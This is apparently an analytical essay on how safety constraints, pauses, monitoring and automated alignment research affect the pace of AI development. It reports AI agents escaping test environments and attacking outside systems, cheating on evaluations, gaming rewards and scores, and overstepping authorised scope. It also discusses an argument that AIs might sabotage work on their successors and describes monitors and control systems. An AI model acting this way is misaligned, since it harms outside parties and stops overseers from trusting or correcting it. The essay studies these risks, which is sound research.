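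Other evidence suggests that laboratories delegate work to AI agents before they trust them. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol despite its cheating in METR's tests, and companies have kept giving more work to agents that misreport it. Some of that may be sensible where the work is easy to check, but competition is also a reason to delegate early. A commenter on Davidson's report worried that if a laboratory delayed for months once its AI was near human level, a more reckless developer might have enough time for an explosion in capabilities. Carlsmith is also very worried that the least cautious developers will push ahead prematurely, and considers restraint on capabilities extremely important even if alignment research can be automated safely.

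If trust drives delegation, laboratories should hand over more work after good safety results and take some back after bad ones. If rivalry drives it, they should delegate more when competitors pull ahead and hardly respond to bad safety news. OpenAI's withdrawal fits the trust explanation, while the continued spread of agents with known faults fits the rivalry explanation better.

Both can also be true. Rivalry may determine how much evidence of alignment a laboratory demands, while alignment research determines whether a system meets that demand. Alignment gains would then still increase delegation, but by less when competition is more intense, because a laboratory with low standards already delegates most of what its AI can do. To measure the effect, a laboratory could compare two models of similar ability, one with better evidence of alignment, and record how much work its staff gave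 to each. The rise in the index can't isolate this effect, because Claude's abilities were also improving.

### Would an AI refuse to build its successor?

Salib (2024), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, argues that a more capable system threatens the AI that builds it for the same reasons it might threaten people. The successor could have different goals and be better at pursuing them. An AI that can't align its successor therefore has a reason not to build one.

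Whether an AI would act on this depends on the order in which it becomes able to recognise the danger, improve AI, and align the improved version. Salib expects these abilities to come in that order, from easiest to hardest. Most people can understand why a powerful AI with the wrong goals would be dangerous, only a few can advance the state of the art, and nobody has solved alignment. The first AIs able to improve themselves would then know the risk but be unable to remove it. Salib predicts that progress will level off for a time around human ability, at least if the AIs can influence it.

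If Salib is right, premise 3 fails completely at that stage. The AIs wouldn't let the capability loop continue until alignment was solved, so an alignment breakthrough would speed up research more than anything else. But the AIs would want a successor aligned with their own goals, which may not be what their developers intend.

Salib argues that an AI couldn't simply give its successor its own goal, because training doesn't reliably produce the goal that the trainer specifies. In one experiment, an AI learned to open chests in a simulated world where keys were scarce. When researchers moved it to a world with plenty of keys, it kept collecting keys it had no use for. An AI that trained a successor would face the same problem, and it couldn't copy its learned goals directly unless it could find them among billions of parameters.

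An AI that copied itself exactly would avoid new training, but the copies could still become its rivals. If it wants to be the one that makes the paper clips, each copy will want that for itself. Faster hardware is a safer way for an AI to improve itself, though it might require something as conspicuous as a chip factory. Salib accepts that the argument doesn't apply to narrow tools with no awareness of their own goals, which people could still use to improve AI. Using such tools is one of Davidson's routes to delegation without proof of alignment.

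Competition might also force reluctant AIs to improve themselves, as it may now be forcing laboratories to build them. But Salib thinks AIs could cooperate better than people, because there would be few of them at first and they might be able to show each other their code. AIs might also try to stop people from building more capable systems by corrupting data, adding bugs or producing false results that lead researchers into dead ends.

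That possibility complicates the earlier example of a scheming AI that does excellent research while it waits for its chance. Such an AI might have a reason to do poor research on its own replacement. Aligning it would then speed up that work, but the laboratory might not realise this, because the sabotage could look like the ordinary difficulty of a hard problem.

The best reply to Salib is that laboratories currently decide whether to build a successor, and they give the AI individual tasks. Claude already does much of the work on its successors, and the pace of Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled. This doesn't refute Salib's prediction, which is about AIs that have stable goals and some influence over whether a successor is built, but it shows that a laboratory can keep using AI to build better AI without the AI wanting it.

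Refusing to help build a successor might not benefit an AI. If the laboratory will train a replacement anyway, a scheming AI may do better to help and try to pass on its own goals. An AI with no goals beyond its current task would have little reason to object. A well-aligned AI could have doubts about a successor that nobody knows how to align, but it could raise them with its developers rather than sabotage the work.

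## How much do safety constraints slow automated research?

When a laboratory doesn't fully trust an AI, it places restrictions and checks on the system that take time or computing power away from research. Each one delays a different part of the research cycle.

| Constraint | What it delays | Form of the cost |
|---|---|---|
| Human approval | The next step of a project | Fixed time per decision |
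| Safety review before a run | The start of training or an experiment | Fixed time per run |
| Isolated computing environments | Work that has to move, or that needs outside tools | Mostly a one-off cost |
| Monitoring | Work in progress | A share of computing power, plus pauses after alarms |
| Tests before internal use | The new model's own work on its successor | Fixed time per model |
| Tests before release | Sales to customers | Fixed time per model |

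OpenAI now uses most of these. On 28 September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documents before any frontier reinforcement learning (RL) run continues. RL trains a model by rewarding it for good results. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) reports that by November, every OpenAI research job in which a model acts as an agent needed an approved safety case, an evidence-based argument that the risks of the work are acceptable. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI also introduced a compulsory alignment test before broader internal use.

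Testing a model before internal use slows the feedback loop directly, because the model can't help build its successor until staff can use it. In the earlier example from Burtsev's model, where gains could at best double every ten months, a test that adds a month to each six-month cycle would raise that minimum doubling time to twelve months. A delay before release mostly costs revenue, since researchers can keep using the model in the meantime.

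### Fixed delays matter more as agents speed up

Suppose a research cycle consists of 80 hours of work and 20 hours of waiting for approval. If agents do the work ten times faster, the work takes 8 hours and the cycle falls from 100 hours to 28. Halving the wait then cuts the cycle to 18 hours.

| Approval time (hours) | Cycle at the original speed | Cycle when work is ten times faster |
|---|---|---|
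| 20 | 100 | 28 |
| 10 | 90 | 18 |
| 0 | 80 | 8 |

At the original speed, halving the approval time makes research 11 percent faster. When the agents work ten times faster, the same change makes research 56 percent faster, while doubling the agents' speed from there would save only 4 hours and make research 17 percent faster. If approval still takes 20 hours, even infinitely fast agents couldn't make the cycle more than five times as fast as it was originally.

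In general, if the work originally takes W hours, agents do it s times faster and approval takes D hours, then

cycle time = W/s + D

and cutting D by 1 percent makes research about D / (W/s + D) percent faster. In the example, this elasticity rises from 0.2 to 0.71. Safety progress that lets a laboratory approve work sooner is therefore worth more as capability grows. Agents can work on other projects while they wait, which recovers some of the time, but a project that builds on the last result still has to wait for it.

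Leaving agents idle also loses more research than it used to. Fortune (2026) reported in September that OpenAI's agents produce more than three days of research output for every day its human researchers work. By that measure, stopping the agents for a day loses about three days of research per human researcher.

Monitoring slows research in a different way, by using compute. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) puts the compute needed for monitoring at roughly 20 percent of the compute used for the inference (running a model) that the company monitors. If a laboratory used all its research compute for monitored inference, it would need 1.2 units of compute for each unit of research, so it would lose about 17 percent of its output. That percentage stays the same however fast the agents become.

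Alarms, however, take staff time. When OpenAI's monitor raises its most serious alert, staff have 30 minutes to show that it is a false alarm, or they are expected to pause the activity. Faster agents don't shorten this window, and more agent work probably means more alerts.

In spring 2026, Anthropic was producing RL environments, the tasks on which a model trains, faster than it could vet them, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). A person had to judge every environment that the automated review flagged, and faults accumulated. The time Anthropic had saved by letting environments through without enough review was lost in April, when it stopped all changes to its environments for about a month and rebuilt the system. During the freeze, it flagged more than 10 percent of the environments in use and had to fix each one before using it again.

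### The stoppages of 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of their test environment and attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic then disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during tests, and UK AISI reported another. OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped part of their work, and both had further stoppages later that year.

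| When | What stopped | For how long | What prompted it |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | Anthropic threw away part of a training run | 3 days of training | The model was gaming its rewards |
| April | Changes to Anthropic's training environments | About a month | Faulty environments |
| Announced 18 August | OpenAI's RL training of its latest models for release | 2 weeks | The Hugging Face attack and Astra's cyber abilities |
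| Until 28 August | OpenAI's largest planned RL run | Longer than 2 weeks | The same |
| August | Anthropic's higher-risk training environments | Several weeks | Unauthorised access during tests |
| 20 September to 1 October | OpenAI's most capable models | 11 days | A model in training gained internet access |
| November to January | The first stage of training for Anthropic's next frontier model | At least 6 weeks | No specific incident |

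The Hugging Face attack disrupted OpenAI's research more than the two-week pause suggests. The company first stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It then went through the workloads one by one, and on 18 August a significant number were still waiting to move to more secure environments. OpenAI wrote of "great cost and delays to frontier research". However, Fortune (2026) reported that smaller training runs, other research and product work continued. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) adds that the company restarted the large run on 28 August but was still holding back some smaller experiments on 1 September.

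The September pause was shorter but affected more of the research loop. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company as saying that it resumed both RL training and internal inference of its frontier models on 1 October. OpenAI's researchers therefore largely had to work without their best models for 11 days. In the same weeks, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of another model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it didn't reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. Shelving a release doesn't necessarily slow research, but a model that oversteps its limits is also harder to use in-house.

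From April, Anthropic also redirected about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and some researchers temporarily left model training to work on safeguards. Its product teams stopped building most new features. Most teams had finished the reassigned work by early summer, before the company discovered the incidents. By 31 August, Anthropic's cyber evaluations and most of its RL training were running again, though some high-risk environments still needed a manual review.

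OpenAI has been training its frontier models again since October, but without internet access, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). In November it introduced Control Room, a system that can stop any single research job within 35 seconds. Future incidents could delay research less if the company can stop one job instead of all its frontier training. But whenever Control Room fails, all research jobs lose access to their models, which is a new source of delay. METR and Redwood Research also found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal safeguards. OpenAI said it had fixed those that affected its production safeguards, but the reviewers hadn't verified the fixes.

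Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, delayed the start of training by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. Amodei also moved more than 100 technical staff from frontier teams to safety-related work.

OpenAI's two general pauses total 25 days, or about 7 percent of a year. The research time lost could be less, since much research continued, or more, since many workloads stayed shut after the August pause ended. METR found that Anthropic's pace of progress had roughly doubled, measured over a period that includes the April freeze and the August pauses. Fast progress is therefore possible under constraints of this size, although nobody knows how fast Anthropic would have gone without them.

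### What does safety training cost in capability?

Safety training could also slow research by making the model less capable or less willing to do legitimate work. The cleanest way to measure this would be to give the safety training to only some copies of a model, then compare how many usable research results each copy produces per dollar. OpenAI's and Anthropic's accounts of the summer include no such comparison, so the evidence is indirect.

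*Path to Astra* compares Astra with the older GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI gave both models the hardest tasks from a cyber evaluation and added decoys that offered a way to cheat. Sol went for the decoys in 56 percent of the tests, while Astra never did and still solved some tasks honestly. Astra is also much better than Sol at cyber work in general, so better behaviour didn't prevent a large rise in capability. But the models differ in many other ways, and Astra might have been even stronger without the safety training.

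Safety constraints are likely to slow everyday use somewhat. Astra refuses 91.5 percent of the forbidden requests in OpenAI's tests of attempts to get around its cyber rules, compared with 59 percent for Sol. OpenAI warns that its safeguards may also interrupt legitimate work, including long-running agent tasks unrelated to security. Automated research consists largely of such tasks. OpenAI's internal monitors are similar, so their false alarm rate also affects research speed.

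Anthropic's evidence suggests that removing training environments that reward cheating may do little harm to a model's research skill. Anthropic deliberately trained a Claude model on 80 real environments of this kind. In simulations, the resulting model attacked outside systems and tampered with its own rewards, and it misbehaved more than it had before this training. The experiment measured conduct, not research skill. Still, an environment that a model can beat by cheating probably teaches it less about solving the task than one it can't.

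Similarly, Anthropic threw away three days of training in February because the model had learned to write notes to a reviewer nobody had mentioned and to collect a reward meant for honesty by piling on caveats. Anthropic went back to an earlier copy of the model and changed the training environments. But a researcher who had to read through those caveats for months would have lost time too.

### Did safety rules slow research, or did missing safety?

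The stoppages can equally be counted as evidence that safety slows research or that a lack of safety does. The companies stopped in order to be safe, but most of the stoppages followed misconduct or faults that better safety work might have prevented.

The case for blaming safety rules for delays is strongest for Astra. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards during development, not just before release, for any model that reaches the "Critical" level of a dangerous capability. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported on 7 August that OpenAI slowed Astra's development under this rule, even though Astra had played no part in the Hugging Face attack. The threshold measures what a model can do, so a perfectly aligned Astra would have crossed it too. Anthropic's delay to January was not prompted by an incident either. People Matters'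 *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* reports that OpenAI's leaders acknowledge the September pause hurt them competitively.

A lack of safety better explains the other stoppages. Based on tests it ran afterwards, OpenAI believes the safeguards it already used for its public products would have prevented the Hugging Face attack. If that is right, OpenAI lost weeks of research because it hadn't applied them to a research environment. Anthropic blames its incidents on poor operational security and two alignment failures. The models may have explained away signs that the systems they were attacking were real, and they were willing to do harm to complete a narrow task. Anthropic later admitted that its pre-release audits had given no warning of misalignment this severe.

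Still, misconduct stops research only if somebody decides it should. In mid-August, OpenAI and Anthropic seemed to disagree about whether it should. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that the company had always said it would act if "model capabilities were outstripping the pace of safety and alignment". Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) contrasts this with Anthropic's statement, a few days earlier, that its most capable models needed no pause as long as it followed its planned safeguards. By the end of the month Anthropic had disclosed pauses of its own, so the two companies do not provide a rough comparison between pausing and continuing.

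Altman's rule resembles the trust factor in the two-stock model, where capability progress slows as safety falls behind. Alignment gains speed up research under such a rule because they keep the laboratory from having to stop. The rule that slowed Astra depends on capability alone, so under a rule like that, better alignment saves time only if it makes the required safeguards easier to provide.

Alignment work should reduce the number of stoppages, because it reduces misconduct. Better detection may increase the number at first, because a laboratory can't respond to misconduct it hasn't noticed. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* reports that OpenAI says its monitor caught the September incident. A company without a monitor might have kept training for those 11 days, at the risk of a much worse incident later.

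A rough calculation suggests that avoided pauses alone don't make up for the research output lost to monitoring. Two pauses like OpenAI's would remove at most about 7 percent of a year's research, assuming everything stops. Monitoring reduces output by up to 17 percent if all research compute goes to monitored inference, and by less than 7 percent only if that share is below about 37 percent. However, OpenAI made wider monitoring part of its preparations for restarting frontier training in August. If a laboratory won't train a dangerous model without a monitor, going without one means a much longer pause.

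Better records could separate the two explanations. For each hour a job is stopped, a laboratory could record whether the check found a real fault. If most checks find nothing, the rules are the main cause of delay; otherwise, the faults are. The laboratory could also run two models of similar ability, one better aligned than the other, under the same rules and count the stoppages. Fewer stoppages for the better-aligned model would show that alignment speeds up research, while equal numbers would suggest that the constraints depend on capability or habit. Moving workloads to secure environments mostly causes a one-time delay, so if OpenAI's research remains slow long after the move, the continuing checks are a more likely cause.

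### Do the constraints hit safety research as hard?

Some of the stoppages directly affected safety research. One of the first things Anthropic stopped was cyber evaluations of unreleased models, which test how dangerous those models are. OpenAI's September pause covered evaluations as well as training. Safety researchers often need models without their usual safeguards, or models trained to misbehave, and a careful laboratory will restrict such work more tightly than an ordinary attempt to make training cheaper.

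Suppose a capability experiment takes 80 hours of work and 20 of approval, while a safety experiment takes 60 hours of work and 40 of approval. Both initially take 100 hours. When agents do the work ten times faster, the capability experiment takes 28 hours and the safety experiment takes 46. The laboratory can then run about 1.6 capability experiments in the time of one safety experiment, although the agents are equally good at both. In the two-stock model, this would lower b, the elasticity of safety research to capability, relative to a.

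The laboratories have partly made up for this by prioritising safety work. OpenAI moved safety and alignment workloads to its new secure environments first, and Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reports that it shifted resources towards safety during the August pause. During the September pause, it set teams of agents to look for ways out of its research environments. They found previously unknown software flaws, which OpenAI fixed before it resumed training. Safety research can therefore continue during a training pause, as long as the laboratory can still use its existing models for it under close supervision.

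Giving safety experiments priority in the approval queue would help in the same way. If the laboratory cut their wait from 40 hours to 20, the cycle would fall from 46 hours to 26, slightly less than the 28 hours a capability experiment takes.

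## Do capability gains speed up safety research equally?

Safety research could gain less from better AI than capability research does, even if its experiments waited no longer for approval. According to the symmetry objection, however, whatever speeds up one kind of research should speed up the other, because a laboratory that can assign a thousand agents to making training cheaper can assign the same agents to detecting deception.

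### What the objection establishes

If AI systems do AI research, progress may become too fast for anyone to solve alignment in time. But the same systems could also do alignment research, which may then speed up by a similar amount. If both kinds of research go ten times as fast, a laboratory that expected five years before a dangerous capability arrives will have only six months, but it will do five years' worth of safety research in that time.

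Alice's argument doesn't require the laboratory to change its priorities. If it keeps spending 5 percent of its resources on alignment, that 5 percent will produce more research as the AI improves. She can even argue that alignment will gain more than capabilities, because capability experiments depend more on scarce chips, so extra researchers help less there.

If Alice is right, faster research alone doesn't make safety fall behind, as in the two-stock model when the elasticities a and b are equal. But her reply doesn't weaken premise 3, because all of the extra speed still comes from capability gains. Safety gains would need their own way to speed up research, such as through honest reporting or wider delegation. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) allows for this possibility, because unsafe systems are hard to use in automated research.

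Alice also assumes that the agents are as useful for safety research as for capability research. The same agents can do both, but they may be more useful for one than the other. Researchers have begun to test how good they are at safety work.

### Ten alignment failures

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Anthropic assigned a team of five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 to each of ten alignment failures, including deception, sycophancy (giving in to a user's false belief) and compliance with disguised harmful requests. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method, trained a small model for about 30 minutes on one chip and submitted it for scoring. It then read the other agents' results and repeated the process for up to 48 hours.

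The study scored each method by how much of the gap it closed between the untrained model's result and a perfect one. Raising a model from 40 to 70 percent, for example, would close half the gap. Each failure had three to five benchmarks, and the study combined their scores with a geometric mean, so a method that made no progress on one benchmark scored zero overall. The agents never saw the test questions and didn't know that one further benchmark existed.

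On all ten failures, the top method beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark. The methods also worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. In an audit where another AI invented new scenarios, they reduced bad behaviour on almost every failure. But the agents hadn't necessarily solved the problems, as the full team closed 23 and 29 percent of the gap in two runs on sycophancy.

The 28 human researchers had up to eight hours for each idea and contributed 30 ideas on seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. An agent cost about $4 an hour, while the human researchers received $150. Chen, Wen and Kirchner don't treat this as a direct comparison in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Anthropic's web version of the study. The people couldn't see their scores and use them to improve their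 ideas, whereas the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 scored attempts. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both scored above zero and passed the check that the model had kept its general abilities.

That check was lenient enough to miss a drop of up to about 11 to 13 points. Instruction-following scores fell on all ten failures, by 9.5 to 12 points on five of them. Following instructions helps make an agent useful in research, so some of these methods might make a model safer but worse at research. The models in this part of the study were too small to do research.

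A smaller experiment came closer to how a laboratory would use automated researchers on its next model. Claude Sonnet 5 had about 60 hours to reduce all ten failures in an early version of Opus 4.8, which scores two points higher than Sonnet 5 on the Epoch index. Using only about 2,400 training examples, Sonnet 5 brought the early version to 65 percent on the alignment audit, compared with 72 percent for the Opus 4.8 that Anthropic released. However, the early version had already had some training relevant to alignment, and the audit covered only these ten failures. Chen and colleagues also did not test whether such improvements survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks, which is how laboratories now build much of a model's skill.

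A monitor found cheating in 39 of the 1,601 attempts, and none of these became a reported method. In most cases, the agent resubmitted an unchanged model to get a higher score by chance. Chen and colleagues note that their agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection.

### A weak teacher and a strong student

An earlier Anthropic experiment tested agents on a more open research problem. People may one day have to supervise AI that is smarter than they are. To study this with present models, researchers let a weak model teach a strong one and see how much of the strong model's ability emerges. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023) defined the usual measure, the performance gap recovered:

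PGR = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher)

The ceiling is the score the strong model reaches when it trains on correct answers. The PGR is 0.75 if the teacher scores 60, the student scores 75 and the ceiling is 80.

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four known methods and reached a PGR of 0.23 on a set of chat tasks. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 then reached 0.97 on the same problem in five days, at a cost of about $18,000.

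The agents' methods transferred less well to other tasks. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the best method reached 0.94 in mathematics and 0.47 in coding, still twice the human result. The second-best reached 0.75 in mathematics but made coding worse. When Wen and colleagues tried one of the leading methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production systems, the model improved by half a point, too little to distinguish from noise. They suspect they applied the method too crudely, but also found that the agents' ideas tend to exploit quirks of the specific models and data they work with.

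The agents also found ways to score well without solving the problem. In mathematics, one noticed that the most common answer was usually right, so it ignored the teacher and told the student to choose that answer. In coding, agents ran the programs to see whether they worked. Others changed one answer at a time and checked whether the score rose, which revealed the correct label. Wen and colleagues hadn't predicted any of these tricks. A laboratory that missed such tricks would overestimate how much AI was speeding up its safety research.

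Success on this problem could speed up later safety research, a feedback loop that the score doesn't measure and the two-stock model leaves out. Anthropic hopes that better weak-to-strong methods could train agents to judge work that has no clear score. But the experiment didn't test this use, and Anthropic chose weak-to-strong teaching partly because it was unusually easy to automate.

### Safety improvement in repeated rounds

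In *ReSI*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tried to make safety improvement recursive. In each round, their system attacks a model with several methods and collects the attacks that succeed. It then searches for a training recipe that makes the model resist them. A new version passes only if it is safer than the old one, still follows instructions and doesn't refuse too many harmless requests. The best version that passes replaces the old one in the next round. If none passes, the process stops.

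The average success rate of one difficult attack method across four models fell from 86 to 31 percent, although the system hadn't trained them against it. The same method succeeded 57 percent of the time against the best of the leading commercial and open models in the comparison.

Zheng and colleagues call the process recursive in a limited sense, because the search procedure and the tests stay the same and only the target model changes. Each round starts from a safer model, but the gains don't compound because the system that searches for improvements gets no better at finding them. Later rounds may be harder, since a safer model gives the system fewer successful attacks to learn from unless somebody adds new kinds of attack. The gains would compound only if the improved model took over the search and did it better because it was safer.

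However, the fixed test compares every new version with the original model, so small losses of ability can't build up unnoticed over many rounds. A system that could rewrite its own acceptance test might improve faster, but it might also make the test worse and learn to pass that.

### Do better agents make better safety researchers?

These experiments show that agents can already do some safety research well and cheaply, but they reveal much less about b, the elasticity of safety research to capability. The main experiments by Chen and by Wen each used a single Claude model as the researcher, so they can't show how much faster the work would go with a better model.

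To measure the difference, a laboratory could give an older and a newer model the same safety problem and the same capability problem. Suppose the newer model needs half as long as the older one for the capability problem but three-quarters as long for the safety problem. It is then 2 times as fast on the capability problem and 1.33 times as fast on the safety problem. Elasticities are calculated on a logarithmic scale, so safety research would respond about 0.4 times as strongly as capability research.

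How much AI speeds up safety research would depend heavily on the problem. Lowering a model's sycophancy score on a benchmark is a lot like raising its coding score, so Alice may well be right that AI speeds up both about equally. The arguments against her mostly concern safety research that has no benchmark score to improve.

### When nobody can score the work

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* divides research into crisp tasks, which have clear criteria for success, and fuzzy tasks, which require judgment. Capability researchers can usually train a model, measure it, change the training and repeat. Alignment researchers want to know whether a powerful model would do something disastrous if it had the chance, but they can't safely test this directly. They have to use substitutes, such as tests on weaker models, and then judge what the results imply for the powerful one. According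 to the paper, human judgment about some of these questions is systematically wrong. A commenter on Carlsmith's essay similarly argues that, in the long run, a company can check its capability research against revenue but can check alignment only against human judgment.

Other sciences have recovered from a lot of bad judgment because later work usually exposes earlier mistakes. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through an invisible medium called the aether, but physicists abandoned the idea after an experiment in 1887 and Einstein's theory of 1905. In alignment, a mistake could instead be exposed by the release of a misaligned system.

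More capable agents might therefore produce far more safety research without making anyone much safer. Suppose AI systems write ten papers concluding that the next model isn't scheming, and all ten rely on the same assumption about how such models work. If that assumption has a 5 percent chance of being wrong, it still has a 5 percent chance of being wrong after a better AI writes a hundred papers that rely on it. The problem spreads further once agents also design the measures of alignment, because a flaw in one measure affects all the research that tries to improve scores on it.

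Laboratories would also struggle to tell whether a new model was better at alignment research. Alignment researchers interviewed for Transformer's *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?* knew of no public benchmark for judging whether a model is ready to do this work, and no agreement on what would be good enough.

Carlsmith replies that much alignment research is ordinary empirical science, which people have a good record of judging. He worries more about conceptual work, where researchers must rely almost entirely on thinking. Capability researchers also need judgment. Two interviewees in *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) thought that AI could easily produce many research ideas and that the hard part would be telling the good ones from the bad. If so, poor judgment would slow capability research too, though capability researchers can try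 an idea and see whether the score rises.

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* suggests two ways to train agents for the fuzzy tasks. One is to train them on similar tasks that people can check and hope that the skill carries over, but nobody can confirm that it did without some way to score the fuzzy tasks themselves. The other is to break a hard judgment into parts that people can assess more easily, though some of those parts may still be hard. The paper also proposes testing agents on finished research projects that were not in their training data and whose results the researchers already know. This would score at least some of the fuzzy work and let a laboratory compare an older agent with a newer one.

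### Work that only people can do

*Intelligence Is Not the Bottleneck*, a position paper for the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, gives a different reason for doubting Alice. It criticises the assumption that more capable AI will automatically make alignment research more productive as the risks grow. Some forecasters infer from this that most alignment work will happen in a critical period of 6 to 12 months. The paper argues that the main barriers are structural and that progress depends on building institutional capacity. This might include staff who can judge the agents' results or secure arrangements for studying dangerous models. If that capacity takes years to build, better agents will add little in the meantime.

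A formula from *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) shows how strongly a remaining human share can limit research. If L is the amount of human labour, α the share of tasks that AI can do, and σ a number below one that measures how easily extra work on one task can replace work on another, then even unlimited computing power can't raise research capacity above

L / (1 − α)^(1/(1 − σ))

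Suppose σ is 0.5 and AI can do 90 percent of the tasks in capability research but only 70 percent of those in safety research. With the same number of people in each, the ceilings are 100 times human capacity for capability and about 11 times for safety. Once safety research is close to its ceiling, faster agents barely help, so b is close to zero. But an agent that can do 80 percent of the safety tasks raises that ceiling from about 11 to 25 times human capacity.

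Capability gains can help safety research a lot when they let AI do tasks that used to need people, but making AI faster at tasks it already does soon stops helping. The 70 and 90 percent figures are illustrations, and nobody has measured either share.

Alice can answer that capability research depends on institutions too, and that companies can choose to build capacity for safety. Anthropic moved more than 100 technical staff to safety-related work when it delayed its next frontier model. But a company has to make that choice early enough, because faster agents don't make new staff and procedures arrive sooner.

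### Which kind of research speeds up first?

An informal forecast, the result of about a week's work, combines several of these concerns. It asks which areas of AI research will first go ten times as fast because of AI, and predicts that most capability areas will get there before most safety areas. The forecaster rated five areas of each kind from 1 to 10 on seven factors, with some help from AI models. Higher ratings mean that AI should speed up the area more easily. Averaging the ratings within each group gives this comparison:

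| Factor | Weight | Safety | Capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear feedback on results | 2.5 | 3.4 | 7.5 |
| Little need for scarce computing power | 2.5 | 8.1 | 4.5 |
| Routine work rather than new insight | 1.5 | 4.9 | 7.1 |
| Short tasks | 1.0 | 5.5 | 5.6 |
| Company incentives to automate | 0.5 | 4.0 | 9.1 |
| Low risk of sabotage by scheming AI | 0.4 | 1.2 | 8.6 |
| Data for training the AI | 0.2 | 3.3 | 6.8 |
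| Weighted average | | 5.21 | 6.45 |

The two groups' scores overlap. Improving pretraining algorithms scores 5.37, because that work needs so many chips. Testing for dangerous capabilities scores higher, at 5.93, as does AI control, at 5.78, which tries to get useful work safely from systems that may be misaligned. Alignment theory scores lowest, at 4.04.

The prediction depends mainly on two guesses that push in opposite directions. Capability research gets much clearer feedback, while safety research needs scarce chips less, as Alice argued. If feedback were equally clear in both groups, the difference between their averages would shrink from 1.24 to about 0.06. Making the averages equal by changing only the weight given to chips would require more than doubling it, to about 5.4. The forecast of a lower response for safety research is therefore only as reliable as its feedback ratings,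 which are opinions rather than measurements.

One critic of the forecast thinks long tasks will slow capability research more than safety research. Testing a model on work that takes a week takes a week, whereas many useful safety tests are short. Some capability work, such as making the same model cheaper to run, avoids this delay. Chen and colleagues expect the opposite for the harder safety problems. Their agents could try hundreds of ideas because each training run took half an hour. But some failures may appear only after an agent has worked for days, and researchers may need many such runs to see them reliably. They worry that this will make alignment improve more slowly than capability.

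Both could be right about different failures. If a hidden goal shows up in short tests, safety researchers can have their agents run thousands of those tests. If it shows up only after a model has worked unsupervised for weeks, each experiment is slow and extra agents help less, unless researchers find a short test that reliably predicts the result of the long one.

Better tests would also address the feedback problem. Wen and colleagues think the main bottleneck in alignment research is moving from finding and trying ideas to designing evaluations. In the study of ten failures, the researchers inspected about 25 examples and 25 model responses by hand before accepting a benchmark. The agents could then work on the failure for 48 hours without the researchers. A new or rare failure has no benchmark, so automated researchers have no score to improve until somebody builds one. Alice's reply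 becomes much stronger if agents learn to build good tests themselves. If only people can build them, that work is part of the human share that limits safety research however capable the agents become.

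## If alignment work speeds up research, does safety gain?

If better alignment lets an agent do more research, it also lets the agent do more capability research, which is an awkward consequence of the main reply to premise 3. Alignment work may save at least as much time as it takes, but a laboratory that reaches dangerous systems sooner could have less safety when it gets there. We can test this in the two-stock model by calculating how much safety (S) the laboratory has when capability (C) reaches a given level.

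### Better models and more trusted models

Alignment work can speed up research by making the model better, as when training on people's preferences teaches it to follow instructions. It can also give the laboratory evidence that the model behaves well, so staff use it more even if the model hasn't improved.

A technique that improves the model adds to both stocks at once. In the example where both elasticities are one and the budgets are equal, the laboratory has 99 units of safety when C reaches 100. Suppose a technique adds g units of safety and h units of capability at the start. The laboratory then skips the safety research it would have done while capability rose by h, so it ends up with 99 + g − h. More generally, if ordinary progress brings r units of safety with each unit of capability, the technique leaves safety better off when

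g > r · h

If safety and capability research have equal budgets, r is 1, and a laboratory that adopts a technique adding 1 unit of safety and 5 of capability loses 4 units of safety overall. If safety research gets only a tenth of the capability budget, r is 0.1, and the laboratory gains half a unit of safety from the same technique. Spillover does the least harm in a laboratory that neglects safety, because little safety work would have accompanied the capability progress that the spillover replaces.

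In the version of the model with the trust factor, by contrast, an early gain in safety shrinks but never disappears. It shrinks because extra safety speeds up capability, which leaves less time for safety research at each level of capability. With the earlier values (a = 1.1, b = 0.8, γ = 0.3), an extra 0.1 units of safety at the start shrink to about 0.03 by the time C is 100. They can't shrink to zero, because the speed-up comes from the extra safety and would end with it. Trust is therefore the safer route, provided that it depends on the same kind of safety that prevents disasters.

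### The dispute over learning from human feedback

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the best-known technique that improved models directly. People compare pairs of answers, and a second model, the reward model, learns to give higher scores to the answers they prefer. Reinforcement learning then trains the language model to write answers that score well. If answers A and B have scores r_A and r_B, the reward model predicts that people will prefer A with probability

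1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

so a lead of one point means a 73 percent chance. Developers don't have to define a good answer, as long as people can recognise one.

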